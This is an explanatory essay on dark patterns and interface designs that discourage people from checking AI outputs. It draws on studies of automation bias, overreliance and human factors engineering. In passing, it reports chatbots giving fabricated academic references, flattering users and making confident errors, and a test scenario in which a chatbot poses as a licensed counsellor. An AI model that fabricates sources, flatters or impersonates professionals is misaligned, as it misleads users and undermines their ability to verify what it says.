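# Dark patterns and interface design that discourage scrutiny of AI outputs

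## Why people check AI outputs less than they could

A dark pattern, also called a deceptive pattern, is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, against their interests. For example, a subscription may take one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Products built on artificial intelligence (AI) can have a similar imbalance. In a chatbot, a search engine that writes its own answers, a coding assistant or a tool that recommends decisions to officials, accepting an output often takes one click, while finding out whether it is right takes minutes. Friction is the time, steps and thought that an interface requires for an action. The effort asymmetry is the difference in friction between accepting an output and checking, rejecting or changing it.

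People would leave some AI outputs unchecked however a product was designed, because checking takes work and they often have sensible reasons to skip it.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Within seconds, four tidy paragraphs appear, with a copy button and a suggested next question below them, perhaps about drafting a letter to the landlord. The page has a small-print warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, but the tenant would have to leave the page to check the deadline. The tenant copies the paragraph with the deadline into an email and sends it without checking it.

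Accepting an output means acting on it as given, whether by sending a drafted email, clicking "accept", copying the output or letting it take effect. Scrutiny is any effort to find out whether an output is right or suitable before acting on it, such as reading it through, opening its sources, testing it or comparing it with something else. Someone can scrutinise an answer thoroughly and then accept it unchanged, so scrutiny is hard to measure from the outside. In *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers reported using 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. That figure measures editing, so it doesn't distinguish outputs that needed no changes from outputs that nobody read closely.

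Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which its chatbot, Claude, produced an artifact, such as a finished document or piece of code, with 8,621 in which it did not. When there was an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* describes this as a correlation. Some users may have run the code or read the document elsewhere, which the chat logs would not show.

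### What checking involves

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for searches they had already planned. Each worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, without knowing that the study was about checking. The participants were trained to evaluate sources, so the tenant would probably find the same steps harder.

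Even people who read the whole answer can be misled, because chatbots often open by paraphrasing the question. Many participants took the paraphrase as a sign that the rest was on topic. One participant asked about a particular impairment and got an answer that mentioned it at the top but gave results about blind people below. When an answer seemed off, participants tended to check their own prompts first, assuming that the mistake was theirs.

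The reader then has to pick out which claims need support, and relies mostly on prior knowledge to do so. Participants who knew a paper or a field noticed when a claim didn't seem to fit what they knew, while those new to a topic often did not verify claims at all.

Next, the user has to find a source. If the answer gives none, they have to ask for one or search from scratch. One participant asked three times and received fabricated references in a proper academic format. When there were links, they sometimes led to a dead or unrelated page. The user also has to judge whether a real source is any good, and participants generally did this outside the chatbot by looking up journals and authors in Google Scholar or a research directory.

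Even with a good source open, people still have to find the relevant passage. One participant searched the original paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase copied from ChatGPT, and got no results. They found the passage only after deleting the word "theory". For others, this method failed altogether because the chatbot had reworded the source. The tools only occasionally gave a precise location, such as a page number.

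The user can now compare the claim with the passage and judge whether the conclusion follows, but this takes subject knowledge that a link doesn't provide. If something is wrong, they must correct it themselves or ask the chatbot to try again. They must also check any new answer, since it may fix one error and introduce another.

The order is different for code and data. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 professional analysts first asked what the tool had done, then asked whether the result made sense once something looked wrong. A common quick check is to look over the shape and contents of the data. Some research reports that this works, while other research reports that it makes people confident in wrong results.

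People can give up or postpone checking at each step. Six of the 16 researchers put it off until they came to use the information in their own work, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out may never happen. The study probably also undercounts skipped checks, since people tend not to say aloud that they have quickly decided to move on.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Skipping a check does harm only if the output was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong outputs and "underreliance" to mean rejecting correct ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly, to also include handing a decision to an AI system when doing so is inappropriate.

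In the narrower sense, both words describe results, so a user who never checks anything but happens to get only correct answers has not overrelied. Automation bias, by contrast, is the habit of following an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation research. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying with automated aids. The term covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice.

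*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how this kind of habit can improve overall performance and still cause errors. Students did simulated flight tasks, and some of the students had an aid that flagged 94 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. But across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

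Not all of this was a sensible way to save effort. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate. They could have checked each instruction with a glance, though this would have taken some attention from the moving target they were tracking. On average, they guessed that the aid flagged about 81% of events, well below the true figure, so they were not overestimating it.

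### When a check is worth its cost

Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that the academics they observed often weighed the effort of a check against its value. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but decided the error didn't matter for the task. The same person did look into where a paper's data came from, because the goal was to understand the dataset.

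A simple rule captures this reasoning. A user who weighs costs should check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that checking finds it, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of checking. Accepting without a check carries an expected loss of p × L. A check removes only the share d of that loss, so p × d × L is what the check is worth.

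Suppose the tenant thinks that 2% of such answers are wrong, that a check would catch 80% of errors, and that quoting a wrong deadline would cost £50 in delay and trouble. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × £50, or £0.80. If it takes three minutes and the tenant values time at £30 an hour, it costs £1.50, so the tenant rightly skips it.

If the answer instead includes a link to the exact passage of the official guidance, the check takes 30 seconds and costs £0.25, so the tenant checks. The chatbot is no more accurate than before. The break-even point in this example is 96 seconds, and a designer can bring the time a check takes above or below it by removing or adding a link.

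Better accuracy has the opposite effect. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the check is worth only £0.20 and the tenant skips it again, even with the link. The tenant is still better off, because the expected loss without checking is now £0.25, compared with £0.45 earlier for checking costs and missed errors together. But the share of answers that are wrong and stay wrong rises slightly, from 0.4% when the error rate was 2% and the check caught four in five errors, to 0.5% with no check.

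The cost of checking, c, also depends on where the user is. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists what raises it in poorer settings: patchy connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and few local reference sources. The same linked answer may be worth checking in a university office but not on a prepaid phone.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the rule predicts. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, overreliance fell when the AI's explanations were easier to check, and also when the bonus for a correct answer rose from $0.01 to $0.50. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) had earlier applied the same idea to computer security, arguing that users who ignore security advice are making a sound economic choice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time, advice that prevents it entirely is worth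 at most 0.98 seconds of each user's day. Herley's reasoning also applies to checking AI outputs, but the numbers may not, because they assume that victims are rare and errors in AI outputs are probably more common.

The rule overstates the value of checking in one respect, because it treats a caught error as a loss avoided in full. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal model in which the worker who catches an error then has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. If the tenant needs £10 worth of time to find the right deadline and succeeds three times in four, catching the error is worth 0.75 × £50 − £10, or £27.50, and the break-even point drops from 96 seconds to about 53. In the model, very small differences in skill at checking can also lead one worker to verify the AI's output and another to accept it unchecked.

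All of this assumes that users have a fair idea of p and d, but most are guessing. One of the academics checked a quotation, found it more or less accurate, and did not check the next two. A single success is weak evidence about a chatbot's error rate, but it may be the only evidence a user has.

### When someone else bears the loss

The L in the rule is the user's own loss. The tenant bears all or nearly all of the loss from an error, but when a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of job applicants, most of the loss from a wrong ranking falls on the applicant.

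Suppose a wrongly low score costs an applicant £2,000 in missed earnings and the recruiter £5 in later inconvenience. With the same 2% error rate and 80% chance of detection, a check is worth £0.08 to the recruiter, or less than ten seconds of time at £30 an hour. It is worth £32 to the applicant, or more than an hour of the recruiter's time. Even without automation bias, a recruiter who considers only their own costs will skip the 30-second check.

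Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about workers and their employers. In their illustrative example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it. A rational worker therefore checks less than the institution would like, and can become less valuable to it after AI arrives. The institution's losses also differ from an applicant's, so an employer could align its staff's incentives fully with its own and still have too little checking from the applicant's point of view.

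Online banking has a version of this problem in which a large company bears the loss. Herley noted that US rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, and that major banks promised to cover the rest. Customers therefore had little reason to check web addresses for signs of fraud.

In medicine, the patient bears the risk when a doctor does not check an AI output. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 in the main set were wrong,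 so these figures do not apply directly to hospitals. The experiment also did not vary who would bear the loss, so it cannot distinguish a doctor's weighing of the consequences from automation bias.

There is only weak evidence that people check more when reminded that they are responsible for the decision, which amounts to raising their own L. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose among job applicants using an AI dashboard. Telling them that the system could make errors led to more checking, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on pilots, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance double-checked the automation more. This may just mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check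 their instruments.

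## When discouraging scrutiny counts as a dark pattern

The tenant who copied a deadline without checking it acted sensibly, given the effort a check would have taken. But the company behind the chatbot was responsible for much of that effort, for example because it left out a link to the official guidance. It is harder to say whether this makes the design a dark pattern. Most familiar dark patterns concern shopping, subscriptions and privacy, and leave people with a charge or a setting they never wanted, whereas someone who skips a check has usually decided to skip it.

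### Where the term comes from

Harry Brignull, an interface designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined "dark patterns" in 2010. On darkpatterns.org, he described them as tricks "that make you do things that you didn't mean to". Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, quote another of his definitions, which focuses more on the designer: dark patterns "are not mistakes", because designers craft them carefully, with a solid understanding of psychology and without the user's interests in mind. Later definitions also differ in whether they focus on what happens to the user or on what the designer intended.

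Gray and colleagues gathered 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and the news, and sorted them into five strategies. Nagging repeatedly interrupts people. Sneaking hides or delays relevant information. Forced action makes people do one thing to get access to another. Obstruction makes a process needlessly hard to dissuade people from it. Interface interference manipulates the display to favour some actions over others.

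Obstruction and interface interference are the types of dark pattern most relevant to checking. One example of obstruction was the job site theladders.com, which charged people to apply for jobs that were often on other sites too. It also disabled text highlighting, which made it harder to copy a job's details and search for it elsewhere. Brignull's list of dark patterns includes "price comparison prevention", where a shop makes it hard to compare its prices with its rivals'. Comparing is a form of scrutiny, so the concept of dark patterns already includes some designs that discourage scrutiny.

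Interface interference includes preselection, where the designer chooses an option in advance, and false hierarchy, where one option looks more important than its equals. TuneUp, an app, offered a "recommended" express installation beside a custom option that worked but looked disabled because its text was grey. A bright "accept" button beside a faint grey "edit" button would have the same structure.

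It is less clear what makes all these designs wrong. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) compared 19 definitions from researchers, regulators and legislation. Eight required the designer to intend the effect, while another eight did not mention the designer's role. Four required the design to benefit the service, and four others required it to harm users. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the term covers a family of related concerns, much as "privacy" does. To explain these concerns, they drew on work by economists on sludge (needless friction), philosophers on manipulation and lawyers on market manipulation.

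They also found two themes in the designs, changing the choices people have and manipulating the information that reaches them. An AI product can do the first by offering no way to edit an output, and the second by leaving out the output's sources. They recommended that researchers choose methods that fit the concern they are studying. Discouraging people from checking AI outputs raises at least two concerns, the user's freedom to decide and the harm to other people when an error gets through.

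### The 2026 list of patterns in chatbots

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US technology policy non-profit, published it in May 2026. The researchers collected named patterns from earlier work on other technologies, dropped the ones that did not fit chatbots and worked out how each of the rest might appear. They then looked for examples and grouped the patterns under five headings: data, misleading information, engagement, false emotional connection and spending.

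This method can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is. Some examples came from news reports and others from the researchers' own conversations with chatbots, which might go differently if repeated. Joshi and colleagues knew of no chatbot examples for at least two of the patterns, including one in which users must pay to avoid losing something they already have.

Two entries relate most closely to checking. In "Reduced Friction", designers make one option easier and the alternatives less prominent. The example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break after a long session. "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to stop is a line of small text that reads "This was helpful". In "Bad Defaults", the company preselects settings that benefit it and relies on people not to change them, as when a chatbot uses conversations for training unless the user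 opts out.

Neither example concerns whether an answer is right, but the same mechanisms easily apply there. An "accept" button can stand out just as "keep chatting" does, and a tool can apply its own suggestion unless the user rejects it. Joshi and colleagues remark that chatbots often feel seamless and authoritative, which makes people less likely to question what they read.

They also count hallucinations, meaning false statements that a chatbot presents with confidence, as a dark pattern. That is too broad here, because a design that makes errors harder for users to catch is a separate fault from the errors themselves, and even a very accurate product could have it.

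### The argument in three premises

The case for applying the term to designs that discourage checking runs as follows.

1. The design makes people check less than they would choose to on reflection, or less than they owe to the people affected.
2. The design causes this, and the system's accuracy does not account for it.
3. The provider benefits, or could cheaply do otherwise.

If all three are true, the design is a dark pattern. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

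### Users who want speed

People use AI tools largely to save time, and many would be annoyed by a product that delayed every answer so they could check it. They may also have considered checking and decided against it. The tenant's check wasn't worth the effort, and on reflection the tenant would skip it again, so the tenant seems to have lost nothing because of the design.

But this treats the cost of checking as fixed, when the provider can change it. A link to the exact passage cuts the tenant's expected cost per question from £1.00 to £0.45, counting both time and missed errors, so a tenant given the choice would take the chatbot with the link. A fair test therefore compares how much people check with how much they would check in the interface they would have chosen, and a design can fail it even if all its users behave sensibly.

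The comparison also keeps fast designs that people want from counting as dark patterns. Someone who asks for a synonym loses almost nothing if it is slightly wrong, and would gain nothing from a slower tool. A user who ignores a link also loses no time.

An interface that discourages checking can be a dark pattern even if users like how quick it is. Gray and colleagues point out that some dark patterns do well in usability tests at the expense of the user's choice. These tests often measure how easily people finish a task, and people finish sooner when they don't check the output.

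The recruiter from the earlier example is a harder case. Checking an applicant's score had very little benefit for the recruiter but a great deal for the applicant. On reflection, the recruiter might still prefer one-click acceptance to every alternative, so a definition based only on the user's interests would not count the design as a dark pattern. The premise includes people affected to cover this case, but applying it requires deciding how much checking a recruiter owes an applicant. That decision has to come from employment law, professional standards or ethics, because research on interfaces can't settle it. User complaints won't reveal such designs either, since the users are content.

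### Systems that are usually right

People should check a system's outputs less as the system improves. The tenant did this when the chatbot's errors became rarer. A low rate of checking is therefore not evidence against an interface.

A company can measure how much an interface's design affects checking by showing two groups the same answers and changing only the interface. Suppose 40% of people check the answers when given links to exact passages, but 10% do when shown only the names of the sources. The design accounts for the gap of 30 percentage points. If a more accurate model then halves both rates, to 20% and 5%, accuracy explains the drop, but the design still accounts for the remaining gap of 15 points.

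Such a test can't show that the extra checks were worth making, because some people who opened a link may have wasted their time. The company would still need to know how many errors the checks caught and how much harm those errors would have done.

High accuracy is a defence for discouraging scrutiny only where users have some way of knowing how accurate the system is, because their beliefs about accuracy affect how much they check. If a polished layout makes a chatbot look more reliable than it is, people will check less because of the design, even though they would give the system's accuracy as their reason. Average accuracy can also mislead them. A chatbot might be right 99% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on local housing rules. If its answers look the same in both cases, a tenant can't tell which ones to check.

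### Effects that nobody intended

The company may not have meant to discourage checking. The team may have added a copy button because users asked for one, and left out links because finding the right passage made the chatbot slow. Gray and colleagues define obstruction as requiring an intent to dissuade, so their definition wouldn't cover this case. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) also distinguishes "anti-patterns", which result from a designer's inexperience or lack of knowledge, from deceptive patterns, which exploit users on purpose.

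The third premise replaces motive with two conditions: the company benefits from the design, and an alternative would have been easy to provide. Neither condition is strict enough alone. Nearly every popular feature benefits the company that offers it. Nearly every product also has flaws that would be easy to fix, and if each of these flaws were a dark pattern, the term would just mean bad design.

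Whether a design counts as a dark pattern can depend partly on what the company knows. A missing link that suppresses useful checks may start as a mistake, but if the company learns of the effect from its own tests or users' complaints and leaves the design alone, it has made a decision, even if it never set out to mislead anyone. This suggests that a design that was not meant to trick people can later become a dark pattern, a possibility that Gray and colleagues raise as a question. For example, a one-click "insert" button may be harmless in a tool that suggests single words, but may no longer be harmless after an update that lets the tool draft whole contracts.

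The term "dark pattern" is also harder to apply to a chatbot's manner than to a button, because designers don't create that manner directly. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can produce flattery and confident errors that nobody planned.

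Joshi and colleagues reply that patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that many of them result from company choices. Developers can also tune a model's tone, and test suites such as DarkBench let them measure some of these patterns before release. But Joshi and colleagues accept that such tuning sometimes fails, so a pattern may persist even when a company is trying to remove it. That company can't easily remove the pattern from the model's wording, but it can still decide what surrounds the wording, including the links, buttons and defaults.

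### Definitions by intent and by effect

The account in Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig's *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) depends least on intent. They borrow the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale, who uses it for deception that is part of how a technology ordinarily works. On this view, a chatbot can mislead people without a trick button or hidden charge. It takes no training to use, it sounds friendly, and people respond to it as they would to a person. Narwane and colleagues suggest that ease of use itself makes the deception hard to notice.

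Narwane and colleagues wrote their position paper to start a discussion, and it reports no experiment. It helps explain how people could come to check less when no single feature of the screen is at fault. An auditor who looks only at screenshots would miss an effect that builds up over weeks. Narwane and colleagues propose audits that follow people's interactions over time.

They ask when ordinary assistance becomes deception but leave the question open. If ease of use is what deceives people, every well-made chatbot is suspect. Comparing an interface with one that users would have preferred gives a clearer boundary, because an easy interface then counts as a dark pattern only if an equally easy design would have left people better able to check the AI's outputs.

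Narwane and colleagues also stress that users take part in their own deception by filling gaps in the conversation with social expectations. They hope that people who realise this can take back some control. They are partly right, since the tenant chose to send the paragraph without checking it. But awareness would not have made the paragraph easier to check, and only the provider could add the link.

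Auditors have a more practical reason to define dark patterns by effect, since they rarely see evidence of intent. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, treats deception in conversation as a material misrepresentation whatever the motive, because a transcript doesn't reveal the motive. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) applies "dark pattern" to some human-like designs whether or not the designer meant to deceive, and notes that designers often see human likeness as merely "nice to have". Joshi and colleagues also identify dark patterns from the user's perspective, regardless of intent.

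The better definition depends on what it is used for. A definition based on effect is enough for finding and fixing dark patterns, and a team that meant no harm loses little if asked to add a link. Intent, or at least knowledge, should matter when assigning blame or punishment, and legal definitions are generally narrower than the ones designers use. The three premises define a dark pattern by its effect but add a condition on the provider, so they fall between a definition based on effect alone and one that requires intent.

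### Autocorrect, code completion and reasons for rejection

Spelling autocorrect has a very large effort asymmetry, because accepting a change takes no effort and rejecting it requires the writer to step in. But the writer can check the change with a glance and undo it in a keystroke or two, and most mistakes cause only slight embarrassment. Most people would choose this design for themselves, so it is not a dark pattern. That reasoning would not apply to the same feature in software for writing prescriptions, especially if it changed drug names without marking them.

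Many coding assistants show a suggestion in grey, which the programmer accepts with one key or ignores by typing on, so rejecting is about as easy as accepting. Checking the suggestion may take far longer, but most of that time goes on understanding the code and would be the same if accepting took five keys. If a programmer fails to check a one-line suggestion, the design is therefore only a small part of the reason. The design is more to blame if the tool inserts 200 lines across several files without showing what it changed, because a list of the changes would make checking much easier and the provider could supply one with little effort.

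The hardest of the three cases is a tool that recommends decisions to officials and requires written reasons from anyone who rejects a recommendation, because the law requires a record. That purpose is respectable, so a definition based on intent would not count the requirement as a dark pattern. But the extra writing is required however accurate the system is, and a busy official may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid it, at the expense of the person whose case it is. An immigration tool at the UK Home Office has a similar imbalance between accepting and rejecting recommendations.

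The answer depends on whether the agency could keep its record in another way. It could ask for a short reason for both acceptances and rejections, or offer a list of common reasons with room for a note. If the law requires a full explanation for rejections alone and allows no such alternative, the law is at fault and the designers bear little blame. If an easy alternative would satisfy the law and the agency knows that officials are avoiding the paragraph, the design meets all three conditions.

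### Pushing people to use AI in the first place

A related complaint is that companies push AI features on people who don't want them. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 programs and apps over four months, starting in September 2024. They looked only at products that had previously worked without generative AI. They drew the examples from their own use, people they knew and open calls on social media. The sample was not representative, so they gave no counts or percentages.

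Beignon and colleagues found AI features in the most prominent places, often in bright colours beside black and white icons. In the note-taking program Notion, pressing the space bar could start the AI assistant by accident. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the conversation list, where users could not remove it. They classified these designs with the scheme in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) and found matches for "false hierarchy", "adding steps" and "bad defaults".

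Their main worry is the environmental cost of this AI use, so they judge the designs by their effect on collective welfare and don't claim anyone meant harm. They also think Brignull's original definition falls short here, because people know they are using AI and suffer no immediate loss. Someone who accepts an answer without checking it is in much the same position.

Still, the two complaints are separate. Beignon and colleagues are concerned with whether people start using an AI feature, while scrutiny begins once there is an output to judge. A company could push its assistant relentlessly but make every answer easy to check, or hide the assistant in a menu and give no sources.

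Sometimes the same design promotes an AI feature and makes its answers harder to check. The search engine Qwant placed a large box of AI-written answers above its web results, so people had to scroll further to compare an answer with other pages, which is the most obvious way to check it.

### What users notice, and whom they blame

People who can spot these designs might correct for them by checking more. Shi and colleagues tested whether people recognise manipulation in chatbot answers. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 and showed each of them 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario had two answers to the same request, only one of which had a manipulative feature. The researchers did not tell participants this, but asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive.

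The overall result is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons, or 82.9%, but also that the average participant recognised roughly 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or about 68%. The figures may differ because some participants who had seen nothing wrong agreed that the pattern was there after the interviewer explained it to them.

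Participants' responses varied by pattern. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 objected to a needlessly long answer about a simple coding bug, 17 to excessive flattery, and 15 to a chatbot that drew on a paywalled article without making its source clear. This last pattern directly affects checking, because people can't easily verify a claim if they don't know its source. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at noticing the patterns.

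Those who missed a pattern often saw it as normal chatbot behaviour. Some thought the long answer was just thorough, and others were satisfied once they found the information they needed. The recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, where nobody sees a clean version alongside or gets asked about manipulation. Shi and colleagues also used only one scenario for each pattern, and the manipulation was always in the wording, so the study can't show whether people would notice a faint "edit" button or a missing link. It also didn't measure whether people who noticed something would go on to check.

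In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative answer. With the unsourced article, they did so in 10 of 19 cases. One participant thought that free access to such material might be bad for society but preferred it personally. These preferences support the objection that users want speed and convenience, although participants were choosing between two sample answers and had nothing at stake if the answer was wrong.

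Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. In another scenario, where the chatbot listed academic references that were probably made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. False references discourage checking because they look like evidence until someone tries to open them. Yet participants were more inclined to see them as a flaw in the technology than as something a company had allowed.

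Shi and colleagues think organisations should be responsible, whatever users believe. Some participants felt that disclaimers made it less clear who was responsible, and one said that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". A small-print warning that the chatbot can make mistakes may therefore lead some users to excuse the company, even if it does not help them find the mistakes.

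## Human factors engineering and error-prone interfaces

Human factors engineering studies how people work with machines in order to design machines they can operate safely. Much of the field comes from aviation, industrial plants and medicine. Its central claim is that if many competent people make the same mistake with a machine, the design is at fault, whatever the designer intended. One nurse who misreads the dose on an infusion pump may just be tired, but if one trained nurse in ten misreads it the same way, the manufacturer should change the display.

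Human factors engineers say "use error" where most people would say "user error". Newman (2019), a usability engineer writing for medical device makers, classes use errors with component failures and software faults, as defects for the manufacturer to deal with. Chatbot users often assume the fault is their own, like the academics who suspected their prompts when an answer looked wrong.

### Why people monitor automation badly

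The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. Designers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable. Bainbridge, a psychologist, pointed out that these designers then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, to watch the system, and to take over when it fails.

Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. A traditional way to keep operators alert was to have them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

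Checking a computer's decisions is harder still if it makes them better than a person would. It takes more factors into account, faster than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" when the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since that same judgement is then a poor standard for checking it.

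Taking over from an automated system is difficult too, because skills fade without use and operators need time to learn what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also described a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A law firm whose junior staff have only approved AI-drafted contracts could have the same problem.

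Only some of this applies to AI outputs. People can usually read a chatbot's answer at their own pace, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. A tenant who knows no housing law can still compare one deadline with an official page. Checking becomes impossible when there is nothing to compare the output with, as with a score that predicts which patients will get worse.

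### Judging a finished solution

Users of current AI tools would recognise how the expert systems of the 1980s worked. These programs were meant to match a specialist's advice in areas such as diagnosis. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a typical session. The user enters the requested data, the machine gives a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Builders judged these systems by how often the solutions were right, and if users rejected the solutions, they saw this as a problem with the users.

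Woods argued that this leaves users to filter out bad solutions with very little help. Someone who sees only the result has to reconstruct which options were ruled out and which facts were doubtful, things they would know if they had worked through the problem themselves. Woods quoted an account of circuit designers whose software did the whole layout. When it finished with five wires unconnected, the engineer had to fix them without knowing why the program had put anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the start. A programmer whose coding assistant has rewritten 200 lines and left one test failing is in much the same position.

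Users could instead solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the machine's. This duplicates the work, and Woods asked whether two parties doing the same work are more reliable than two that contribute different things.

Users may also have less power to override the machine than they seem to. They are responsible for the outcome, but if overriding a correct solution would have serious consequences for them, the safest course is to accept everything. Others always reject the machine's output and find grounds to call it unreliable. Woods thought both responses were likely when people could only accept or reject.

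Woods wanted machines to help earlier, for example by criticising the user's own plan or warning of side effects. Studies of people consulting computer specialists gave this some support. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for a few facts and delivered a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the person had. But Woods reported no experiment comparing the two kinds of machine, so the paper doesn't show how many more errors users would catch.

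### Misuse, disuse and complacency

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these failures names that the field still uses. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance, although disuse also covers people who never switch the tool on. Automation abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will perform afterwards. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. For example, if a hospital's staff accept every recommendation, the cause may be how managers introduced the tool.

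One experiment casts doubt on the idea that complacent people are to blame for the misuse of automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's complacency about automation with a questionnaire, then tested how many of an automated system's failures they noticed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call this result unexpected. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but add that this needs more research. If they are right, an employer that picked sceptical staff to supervise an AI tool could end up with more missed errors.

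How much else people have to do seems to matter more. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This fits Skitka's experiment, where students had to track a moving target as well as check gauges. An official with 40 cases to clear by the end of the day is under similar pressure. A company that tests its screen on people with nothing else to do will learn little about how that official would use it.

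### Matching trust to reliability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Their example of too much trust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of too little trust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

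Trust should match what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. They also define resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If one tool is right 95% of the time and another 60%, someone who expects 90% from the first and 85% from the second has poor resolution. Specificity is how much people's trust varies between a system's functions. Users would need high specificity with the chatbot described earlier, which was less accurate on local housing rules than on other topics.

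Lee and See's first advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend showing how well the automation has performed and how this depends on the situation. They also recommend showing intermediate results in a form that users can follow. This is harder with a language model, because even its developers can't fully explain how it reaches an answer. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people understand when to rely on it.

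A display's design can raise or lower users' trust. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another, the display's brightness showed how reliable each source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. A company that measures success by the share of suggestions people accept has a reason to want more trust, whether or not its product warrants it.

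### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often cause false alarms by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* adds that when hazards are rare, a system that seldom misses one will give even more false alarms.

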